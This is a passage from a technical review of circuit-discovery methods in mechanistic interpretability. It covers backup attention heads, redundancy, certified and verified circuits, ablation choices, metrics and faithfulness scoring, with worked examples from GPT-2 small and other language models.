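In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and removing either one changes nothing. The gradient is also zero for both, because b's influence is multiplied by 1 − q = 0. Any score that uses only these three quantities must give b and n the same value. Once the main path is removed, removing b lowers the logit difference by 2, while removing n still changes nothing. If "Mary" and "John" are the only two tokens, the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so b's score is 0.88 × 0.12 × 2² ≈ 0.42 and n's score is 0.

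The expression in square brackets is the arithmetic form of "q OR b", so a denoising experiment would also find this backup. In a corrupted run where q and b are both 0, restoring b brings the difference back to 2. The proof covers only scores from the intact model. Denoising misses b if b stays at 0 until the main path disappears, but CoAx still finds it because CoAx removes b after b has become active.

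The method also saves a great deal of computation, because a researcher doesn't have to measure a head's interactions with members of S one by one. The difference between the head's two effects equals the sum of all these interactions, in pairs, triples and so on. But interactions can cancel in the sum, and a researcher can't tell from the score which member of S a head backs up. Scoring 141 candidate heads takes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 runs over the prompts. On a single GPU, Gong and colleagues needed about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

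### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx could recover the eight Backup Name Mover Heads after removing the three Name Movers. Some baseline and incompleteness figures differ between versions of the paper, and those given here come from the third version. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

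| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the Name Movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

An ROC-AUC of 0.941 still means that, on average, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a backup. Average precision, a stricter measure, is 0.557 for CoAx and 0.098 for the best score from the intact model. The top eight heads would be a useful list of candidates, but would include several that are not on the 2022 list.

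Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads for their direct effect on the logits after the same knockout, so some agreement is built in and the controls matter more than the headline number. Measuring how much that direct effect grows gives an ROC-AUC of 0.971.

Any large disruption might make the same heads look important. To test this, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets gave a ROC-AUC of 0.40 ± 0.13, no better than guessing. The backups stand out only when the experimenter removes the heads they back up. Holding the normalisation layers at their clean values raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, mainly by suppressing growth in the other heads.

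In another control, they removed the Name Movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 ± 0.37 for eight random heads. So some of the heads CoAx selects from outside the documented list probably take part in the repair too.

### Does adding the backups complete the circuit?

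Gong and colleagues then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked them. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how the circuit and the model responded to losing the Name Movers. Adding the eight heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit scored 0.30. This test covers a single knockout, whereas the 2022 criterion covers every subset of the circuit, including the subsets found by greedy search on which the 26-head circuit failed.

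Two comparisons weaken this result. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the knockout, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18. Gong and colleagues reply that knocking out those heads resembles knocking out the documented backups much less than the CoAx knockout does. But the resemblance is not very close for CoAx either. The CoAx and backup knockouts gave logit differences 0.99 apart, compared with 1.24 for random heads, in a model whose intact logit difference is 2.57. The match in the full output distribution was clearer, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

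The evidence outside this circuit is positive but weaker. For Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, Gong and colleagues correlated CoAx scores with the amount of repair each head carried. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but it averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, completing a circuit of induction heads with the heads CoAx chose worked better than completing it with random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than using the model's next-strongest induction heads.

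The score also detects only one kind of repair. The two negative heads contribute to the repair by suppressing the answer less, so their effects shrink and they should get negative scores. CoAx also requires the experimenter to know S beforehand, but a greedy search can supply it. If the search has returned B from an OR gate, removing B can expose A.

### Methods that prove something about the circuit

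Other researchers try to prove properties of the circuit that a search returns. Their methods prove different properties, and none proves every property an experimenter might want.

*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) defines a circuit to account for redundancy. It looks for the smallest set of heads such that any K of them, added back to a model without the set, restore a given share of the lost performance. An exact search would have to examine about as many subsets of heads as the model has, so the method samples N subsets of K heads at each step. The paper proves that the expected number of bad sets missed shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2NK × d²), where d is the gap between the actual share of unimportant heads and the share the method tolerates. In the experiments on Gemma-9B, N and K were both 10, so the factor is 0.14 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.0003 for a gap of 0.2.

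The bound assumes that a subset with too many unimportant heads always falls below the threshold, which was only 25% of the lost performance in the experiments. Chowdhary and colleagues also measured performance by training a simple classifier on the model's final internal state, so the heads they found are sufficient for the information to be present there, but the model may not use it.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove that a circuit does not change when someone edits the set of prompts used to find it. They take any search method, delete each prompt with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A connection enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. It stays out if it is absent from more than τ of them. In between, the method makes no decision and leaves the connection out. With 99.9% confidence,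 each firm decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. To guarantee r = 5 at the same τ, the method must delete about 89% of the prompts in every run, which works only with a large set of prompts. Because the method can reuse saved model runs, 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search.

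Anani and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Their circuits still gave the right answer every time, with 58% fewer connections than the ordinary search needed on the indirect-object task, 38% fewer on a harder version of it, and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. The indirect-object circuit shrank from 30% of the model's connections to 13%.

They regard connections that come and go between runs as noise or accidents of the prompts, but redundancy produces the same pattern. Suppose a search keeps one of two interchangeable connections, depending on which prompts remain. Each connection appears in about half the runs, so neither reaches 95% and the certified circuit omits both. Their circuits for GPT-2 small still worked, so any such omissions did no visible damage. But a stable circuit may be incomplete, and someone looking for backups might do well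 to examine the connections the method left undecided.

### Proofs about how the circuit behaves

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a fixed distance of the whole network's, either for every input in a continuous region or for every replacement value that inputs in such a region can produce. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then check the distance between the two outputs with a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs.

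They tested this on small image classifiers, whose circuits had between about 5 and 66 neurons or filters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary search checked a sample of inputs and took 0.2 seconds. Only 46.5% of its circuits stayed faithful across the whole region around those inputs. The version with proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit, and all of its circuits stayed faithful, with an average of 19 filters instead of 16. The ordinary search did worse on other images, with 27.6% of its circuits staying faithful for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for images from a taxiing aircraft.

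Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and their method has not been applied to a language model. Even a complete proof of this kind shows only that the circuit is sufficient over the region, and doesn't rule out other sufficient circuits.

### Several minimal circuits

Researchers often ask for the smallest faithful circuit, in the hope that only one will remain. Hadad and colleagues show how many meanings "smallest" can have with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Six components compute

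v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
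| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal example still contains the superfluous pair v₂ and v₃, which cancel each other. Removing one component at a time would never reveal this. Even subset-minimality leaves five circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Three of them, {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}, share no components.

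A greedy search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This condition, called monotonicity, fails in the toy network, where v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. It also fails for ordinary faithfulness scores in language models. In GPT-2 small, the 13-head naïve circuit came closer to the model's average score than the 26-head circuit that contains it. Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic if it covers both inputs and replacement values, and if the region of replacement values includes the region of inputs and allows values from different inputs to be mixed.

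Under monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues can also find the smallest circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are sets of components without which the model stops being faithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest circuit. In an AND gate, {A} and {B} are both blocking sets, so the circuit needs both components. In an OR gate, the only minimal blocking set is {A, B}, so the circuit needs only one of them. A blocking set with two or more members, none of which blocks alone, is thus a redundant group, so a list of blocking sets is more useful than the final circuit to a researcher looking for backups. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. For the heads of GPT-2 small, such a search would again have to cover 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

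### Making the circuit unique

Minimality can't distinguish between two equally small circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with an OR gate, in a system where A and B both copy an input X and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A} and {B} are both faithful, and each has one component. The proposed remedy is to compare the circuit with the model on ordinary inputs and also after changing single components. Changing a component outside the circuit can alter the model's output but not the circuit's.

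| Input and change | Whole model | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} agrees with the model in every row. The upper two rows are noising tests and the lower two are denoising tests. With two components, either pair of rows is enough to single out {A, B}. With three interchangeable components, any circuit containing two of them would also pass the noising tests, because both the model and the circuit still work after losing one. The denoising tests would reveal the missing component, because activating it changes the model's output but not the circuit's.

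Researchers don't yet know how often real models contain several equally good circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the possible circuits in very small networks and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour with no error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with few connections in common both preserve a transformer's accuracy if their total contributions to the output differ by less than half the margin by which the right answer scores highest. The theorem treats the later layers as approximately linear and assumes that two such circuits exist.

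For trained language models, the evidence is mixed. Punzo and colleagues took the failure of their second search as evidence that their animacy circuits are not just one choice among many equivalents, but that search could have missed alternatives that share early connections with the first circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) used a more thorough check on a smaller scale. In language models from three families, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that an ordinary demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

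## Choices that change the verdict: prompts, replacement values and metrics

Two studies of the same behaviour can report different circuits because the model contains interchangeable parts, or because the experimenters used different corrupted prompts, replacement values or metrics.

### Which words to change

A patch can find a component only if its activation differs between the two prompts. Here are three ways to corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary":

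| Corrupted sentence | What changes | What a patch can find |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave a drink to" | The answer is now "John", the second name | Components that track which name is the answer, or its position |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave a drink to" | The answer is now "John", but still the first name | Components that track the name, but not ones that track only its position |
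| "When Alice and Bob …, John gave a drink to" | Both candidate names, and no name repeats | Components that carry the names or notice the repetition |

Zhang and Nanda tried the first and third corruptions on GPT-2 small. They restored each attention head's clean output in the corrupted run, averaged the effect over 500 sentences, and flagged heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With the first corruption and the logit difference as the metric, they flagged three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, one induction head, both Negative Name Movers, and one of the three Name Movers. With the third, they flagged all three Name Movers and both negative heads, but no S-Inhibition Heads.

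The third corruption misses the S-Inhibition Heads because they only steer the Name Movers. Neither "Mary" nor "John" is among the first two names in the Alice-and-Bob sentence, so better steering can't bring back "Mary". Copying an S-Inhibition Head's output from that sentence into the clean run, where both names are present, removes the steering and should damage the answer. With this corruption, the head would look necessary but not sufficient.

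Using prompts that differ only slightly during a search also helps with noising, because noising tends to flag too many components. To confirm a finished circuit with a circuit-only run, Heimersheim and Nanda instead recommend corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Gao and colleagues point out that patching misses a critical part of a circuit if its activation varies between pairs of prompts but not within any pair. Suppose the answer is the first name in half the pairs and the second name in the other half, and its position is the same in both prompts of each pair. Patching between the two prompts then never disturbs the position signal, however many pairs the experimenter runs. Replacing the activation with its mean over the whole dataset would disturb it.

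The corrupted run often reveals an unsuitable corrupted prompt. If the model still favours "Mary" on the corrupted prompt, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small, and the normalised scores, which divide by that gap, become erratic. If the gap is large but no single patch closes much of it, the prompts may differ in too many ways.

### Noise instead of words

Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, as in causal tracing, avoids the need for a matching second prompt with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped tokens on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", by restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but with swapped tokens the peak was hard to see and two to five times lower, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored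 together.

Adding noise doesn't always make effects look more concentrated than swapping tokens does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave up to four times the concentration that noise gave.

On the indirect-object task, noise and swapping flagged different heads under every metric. Noise on the second "John" flagged a Duplicate Token Head that swapping had missed. With probability or KL divergence as the metric, noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although this head, which also detects the repeated name, normally helps. The head reads the noised embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared in the noisy run.

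Noise also disrupted the Name Movers. On clean prompts they gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name, and swapping tokens kept this pattern with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' signals under noise recovered only 0.49 of the gap in the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after a swap. So noise can make a component look insufficient by breaking the parts that should read the restored signal.

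These were all denoising tests. A necessity test with noise-corrupted activations would have the same weakness, but it would probably make components look more necessary, since abnormal activations can disrupt the clean run. Noise that is slightly too weak makes them look less necessary because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, the model can then recover the right answer despite the corruption.

### What replaces an activation

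For a necessity test, the experimenter must also choose what replaces the original activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can impair the model. It can delete information the model was using, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers by inserting information that points to a different input, or that conflicts so badly with information elsewhere in the network that later activations become incoherent.

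To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value a that minimises E[D(model with the component set to a, intact model)]

D measures the distance between the two outputs, and the average is over the task's prompts. The constant a\*, found by gradient descent, is the single replacement value that does the least average damage. A random replacement chosen independently of the prompt can't do better, because it amounts to drawing a constant for each prompt, and the average damage over such draws can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

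For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the component's value with zeros, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean, 17.7% as much as replacing it with its value on a random prompt from the task, and 88.9% as much as replacing it with its value on a matched prompt. The matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, which probably keeps the inserted value compatible with the rest of the run.

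Each value has its own bias in a necessity test:

| Replacement | Can overstate necessity | Can understate necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Later layers rely on a constant part of the output | Zero happens to favour the right answer |
| Mean | The average resembles no value the model normally produces | The component supplies something every prompt in the dataset needs |
| Matched prompt | The inserted value argues for a wrong answer | The component does the same work on both prompts |
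| Optimal constant | Seldom, since it is the mildest constant | The component's whole job is to supply a constant |

In a circuit-only run, harsher replacement values outside the circuit make it look less sufficient. On the indirect-object task, the best 1,000-connection circuits Li and Janson found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those found with replacement values from matched prompts, and 62% less than those found with mean values.

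Li and Janson prefer optimal ablation partly because hand-built circuits look better under it. Under the other three ablation methods, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one had 84–85% less loss than it did. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one had only 29% less. This argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is nearly right, but its 26 heads failed the completeness test in the paper that proposed them. The fitted constants may also improve a circuit's score. They can't carry information about the particular prompt, but they can carry information common to the whole task, such as the fact that a name should come next.

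The choice between zeros and means as replacement values may depend on what the circuit has to explain. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller and two colleagues advise using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means if the researcher takes that behavior as given.

The same thing happens in a tiny compiled transformer that computes, at each token, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which is identical for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an exact copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zeroing removes the information and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers found that three search methods based on resampling failed to recover the circuit, but they were comparing the results with the circuit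 defined by zero ablation. All three methods perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling.

Trying a different replacement value reveals a bad choice if the verdict changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a method of further training that concentrates a behaviour in a small circuit. In that paper, circuits for completing docstrings found with matched-prompt replacement scored 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

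Where the replacement is made matters as much as its value. An attention layer's output matrix mixes the results of all its heads. It is easy to mistakenly zero a slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which removes part of every head instead of isolating one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.057) between the effects measured this way and those measured by zeroing each head before the mixing. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

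Li and Janson also applied their constant to causal tracing, replacing the subject's embeddings with it instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30–34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no such window recovered more than 20.2% after noise. For windows centred on layers 15–23, average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. These results separate the layers more clearly, but they fitted a separate constant for each restored component, choosing the one that made restoration work best, so the high figures are closer to the most a layer could recover than to what it recovers after a neutral corruption. The low figures are more convincing because those layers had the same advantage.

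### Metrics and thresholds

The logit difference suits searches because components add to the residual stream, so their direct contributions to the metric are roughly additive too. Probability distorts these contributions. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but a probability of 30% to about 76%. The same component can therefore look trivial or decisive depending on the token's starting probability.

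The choice of metric can shift the measured effect from one part of the prompt to another. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers at each subject token after a swap, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle ones measured by probability, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

Accuracy is harsher, because it changes only when the right answer overtakes the others. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the logit difference, and the rest of the model contributes −2.5. Restoring the heads one after another in the corrupted run gives:

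| Heads restored | Logit difference | Normalised score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

When the heads are restored cumulatively and scored by accuracy, the third seems to account for the whole effect, although any of the five could have been third. If they were tested one at a time, none would seem to matter, because restoring one leaves the answer wrong and corrupting one in the clean run leaves it right, with a logit difference of 1.5. Restoring the residual stream layer by layer is also a cumulative test, because each layer's state contains everything earlier components have written. If accuracy jumps at one layer and doesn't change before or after it, that is a reason to look at a continuous metric.

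KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it doesn't need a chosen wrong answer and suits behaviours without an obvious one. However, it also registers changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is easier to justify for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the runs exist, and trusting the logit difference where the results conflict.

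### Components that work against the answer

Heads that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, get a negative score under denoising and push the score above 1 under noising. Using probability as the metric can hide the negative scores. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching Negative Name Mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their cutoff. They did find the head using the logit difference, which has no such lower limit. A noising test could have shown a larger effect, since the probability in the clean run was 0.48 and had room to rise.

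Opposing heads also make a whole circuit's score hard to interpret. Suppose four heads each add 1 to the logit difference, two opposing heads each subtract 1, nothing else affects it, and "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens.

| Heads running | Logit difference | Share of the model's score | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six (the model) | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Four supporting | 4 | 200% | 0.13 |
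| Two supporting | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| One supporting | 1 | 50% | 0.07 |

A circuit that leaves out the opposing heads scores 200%. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small also scores above 100%, reaching 114% without its two negative heads. KL divergence counts the excess as an error, and here it ranks the four-head circuit below the one-head circuit.

The divergence is zero for the circuit in the third row, which omits four of the six heads and reproduces the output exactly. In a real model, the omitted heads would also affect other tokens, and their effects would vary from prompt to prompt, so an exact match is unlikely to hold across a dataset. But a low divergence doesn't prove that the circuit includes the opposing heads.

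*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, splits faithfulness into two measures. Both use a curve of the circuit's score at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's components to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, so it favours methods that find components supporting the answer, and scores above 100% raise it. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line at 100%, so scores above 100% count against a method just as scores below it do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both measures. The ratio is suitable for finding what promotes a behaviour, but the distance is needed to support a claim that a circuit reproduces the model.

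### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues varied only the evaluation, keeping the model and circuit fixed, to test how much these choices change the score of a published circuit. That circuit, the 26 attention heads for identifying indirect objects, had originally scored 87%.

Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole heads, raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with values from single prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions the circuit specifies. The median score was well above 100% when ablating connections and respecting the positions, the version closest to what the original researchers had claimed, while some other versions gave scores below 0%. The score was also higher for sentences in which the subject comes first, and it rose with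 the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

The order of averaging also changed the score. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.05, or 98%. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 1,000%, is 538%. Miller and colleagues saw scores of tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, and near-zero denominators are a likely cause. Even without the outliers, the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

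So a circuit that is faithful on average can still fail on individual prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that a circuit faithful on a set of prompts is faithful on every subset, up to the same tolerance, but this is false when faithfulness is measured as an average. If the model gets every prompt right and a circuit gets 80% right, the circuit is faithful within 20 percentage points on the whole set but gets every prompt in the remaining fifth wrong.

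Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the scores at least rank circuits correctly, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared circuits of equal size that the same search method had found for the same task, including indirect objects and greater-than. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they resampled everything outside the circuit and measured how often it gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the intact model's own answer. Across four tasks in pretrained language models, the better-scoring circuit did worse on this second measure in 18.0% of pairs when they computed the score by resampling the rest of the model, 27.6% when they used means, and 41.2% when they used zeros. Probability and logit differences did about as badly as KL divergence under resampling.

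The second measure is a circuit-only run with resampled activations, so "worse" means worse under resampling. The higher rates for means and zeros therefore partly reflect disagreement between replacement values. Under resampling, the wrongly chosen circuit was also only one to two percentage points worse on average. The gap can be much larger. When Geng and colleagues edited the known greater-than circuit to create rivals of equal size, ranking by zero ablation was wrong for 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

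They attribute the errors to the changes made to the rest of the network when a circuit is tested. To check this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one such restoration corrected the ranking, on new prompts as well. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. In 60 cases, though, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough. A circuit can therefore look insufficient because it lacks a few inputs that were not counted as part of it.

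### Prompts and random baselines

The prompts used to find a circuit affect which connections it contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this on a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and must produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they ran the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC on words from each of four frequency bands and on a mixed control, three times each with new words.

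Circuits from different bands had different connections, but three runs on the same band differed almost as much, so the differences between bands are weak evidence of specialisation. In the largest model, only 21–27% of a band's connections appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. When the researchers added the connections unique to one band to the core that all bands shared, accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as on that band.

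The original band kept a small accuracy advantage under resampling, between 0.016 and 0.029. The advantage was not significant under mean ablation and nearly vanished under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence because zeroing left the circuits of the three larger models near chance, where no difference could have appeared.

Their method can detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed with separate ablations that the two rules used different components. Connections specific to one rule then gave no benefit on the other, so an insensitive test can't explain the frequency results. Appearing in one extraction isn't enough to show that a connection is necessary for the task. In every model but the smallest, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions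 recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked.

They also compared each of the 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that each circuit is better than chance, with a p-value of at most about 1/101, but the test is even easier to pass than the one in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where the random circuits kept 90% of the connections. The largest model's circuits keep about 2.8%, so the probability that a random set contains any given route of three connections is about 0.028³, or one in 45,000.

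A necessity claim needs a baseline that removes a random set of components from the intact model. In *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the indirect-object circuit reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting an equal number of random connections left it at 0.98. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also selected its five heads on one part of the data and tested their effect on another, using 1,000 draws of matched control heads. Without that split, the top-ranked heads would look impressive even if they had only happened to do well on the prompts used to rank them.

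### What a report has to state

Miller and colleagues reduce an ablation experiment to six choices. For the 87% score of the indirect-object circuit, they are:

| Choice | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads |
| What the experimenter replaces | Whole outputs, not single connections |
| Replacement value | Mean over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | Circuit heads stay intact only at their specified positions |
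| Direction | Removing clean values from a clean run |
| Set replaced | Everything outside the circuit |

The seven published studies that they tabulated all differed from one another in at least one row, so their scores are not directly comparable.

To repeat an experiment, a reader needs the clean and corrupted prompts and the number of prompts behind any mean, as well as the six rows. A paper should also report the metric's raw values in the clean and corrupted runs and the order of averaging, since these can't be recovered from a normalised score. With any average, it should give the spread across prompts and the worst cases. If a search found the circuit, the paper should give the threshold, the number of repeated searches, the results of a test on prompts the search didn't use, and the score of random sets of the same size under the same test.

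The claim should also name its conditions. Readers can't check "these heads are necessary" unless it is made specific, as in "replacing these heads' outputs with their values from the name-swapped sentence lowers the mean logit difference from 3.5 to 0.4 on 500 new sentences." Publishing the code provides details that even careful descriptions tend to omit, such as whether the experimenters zeroed a head before or after the matrix that mixes it with the others.
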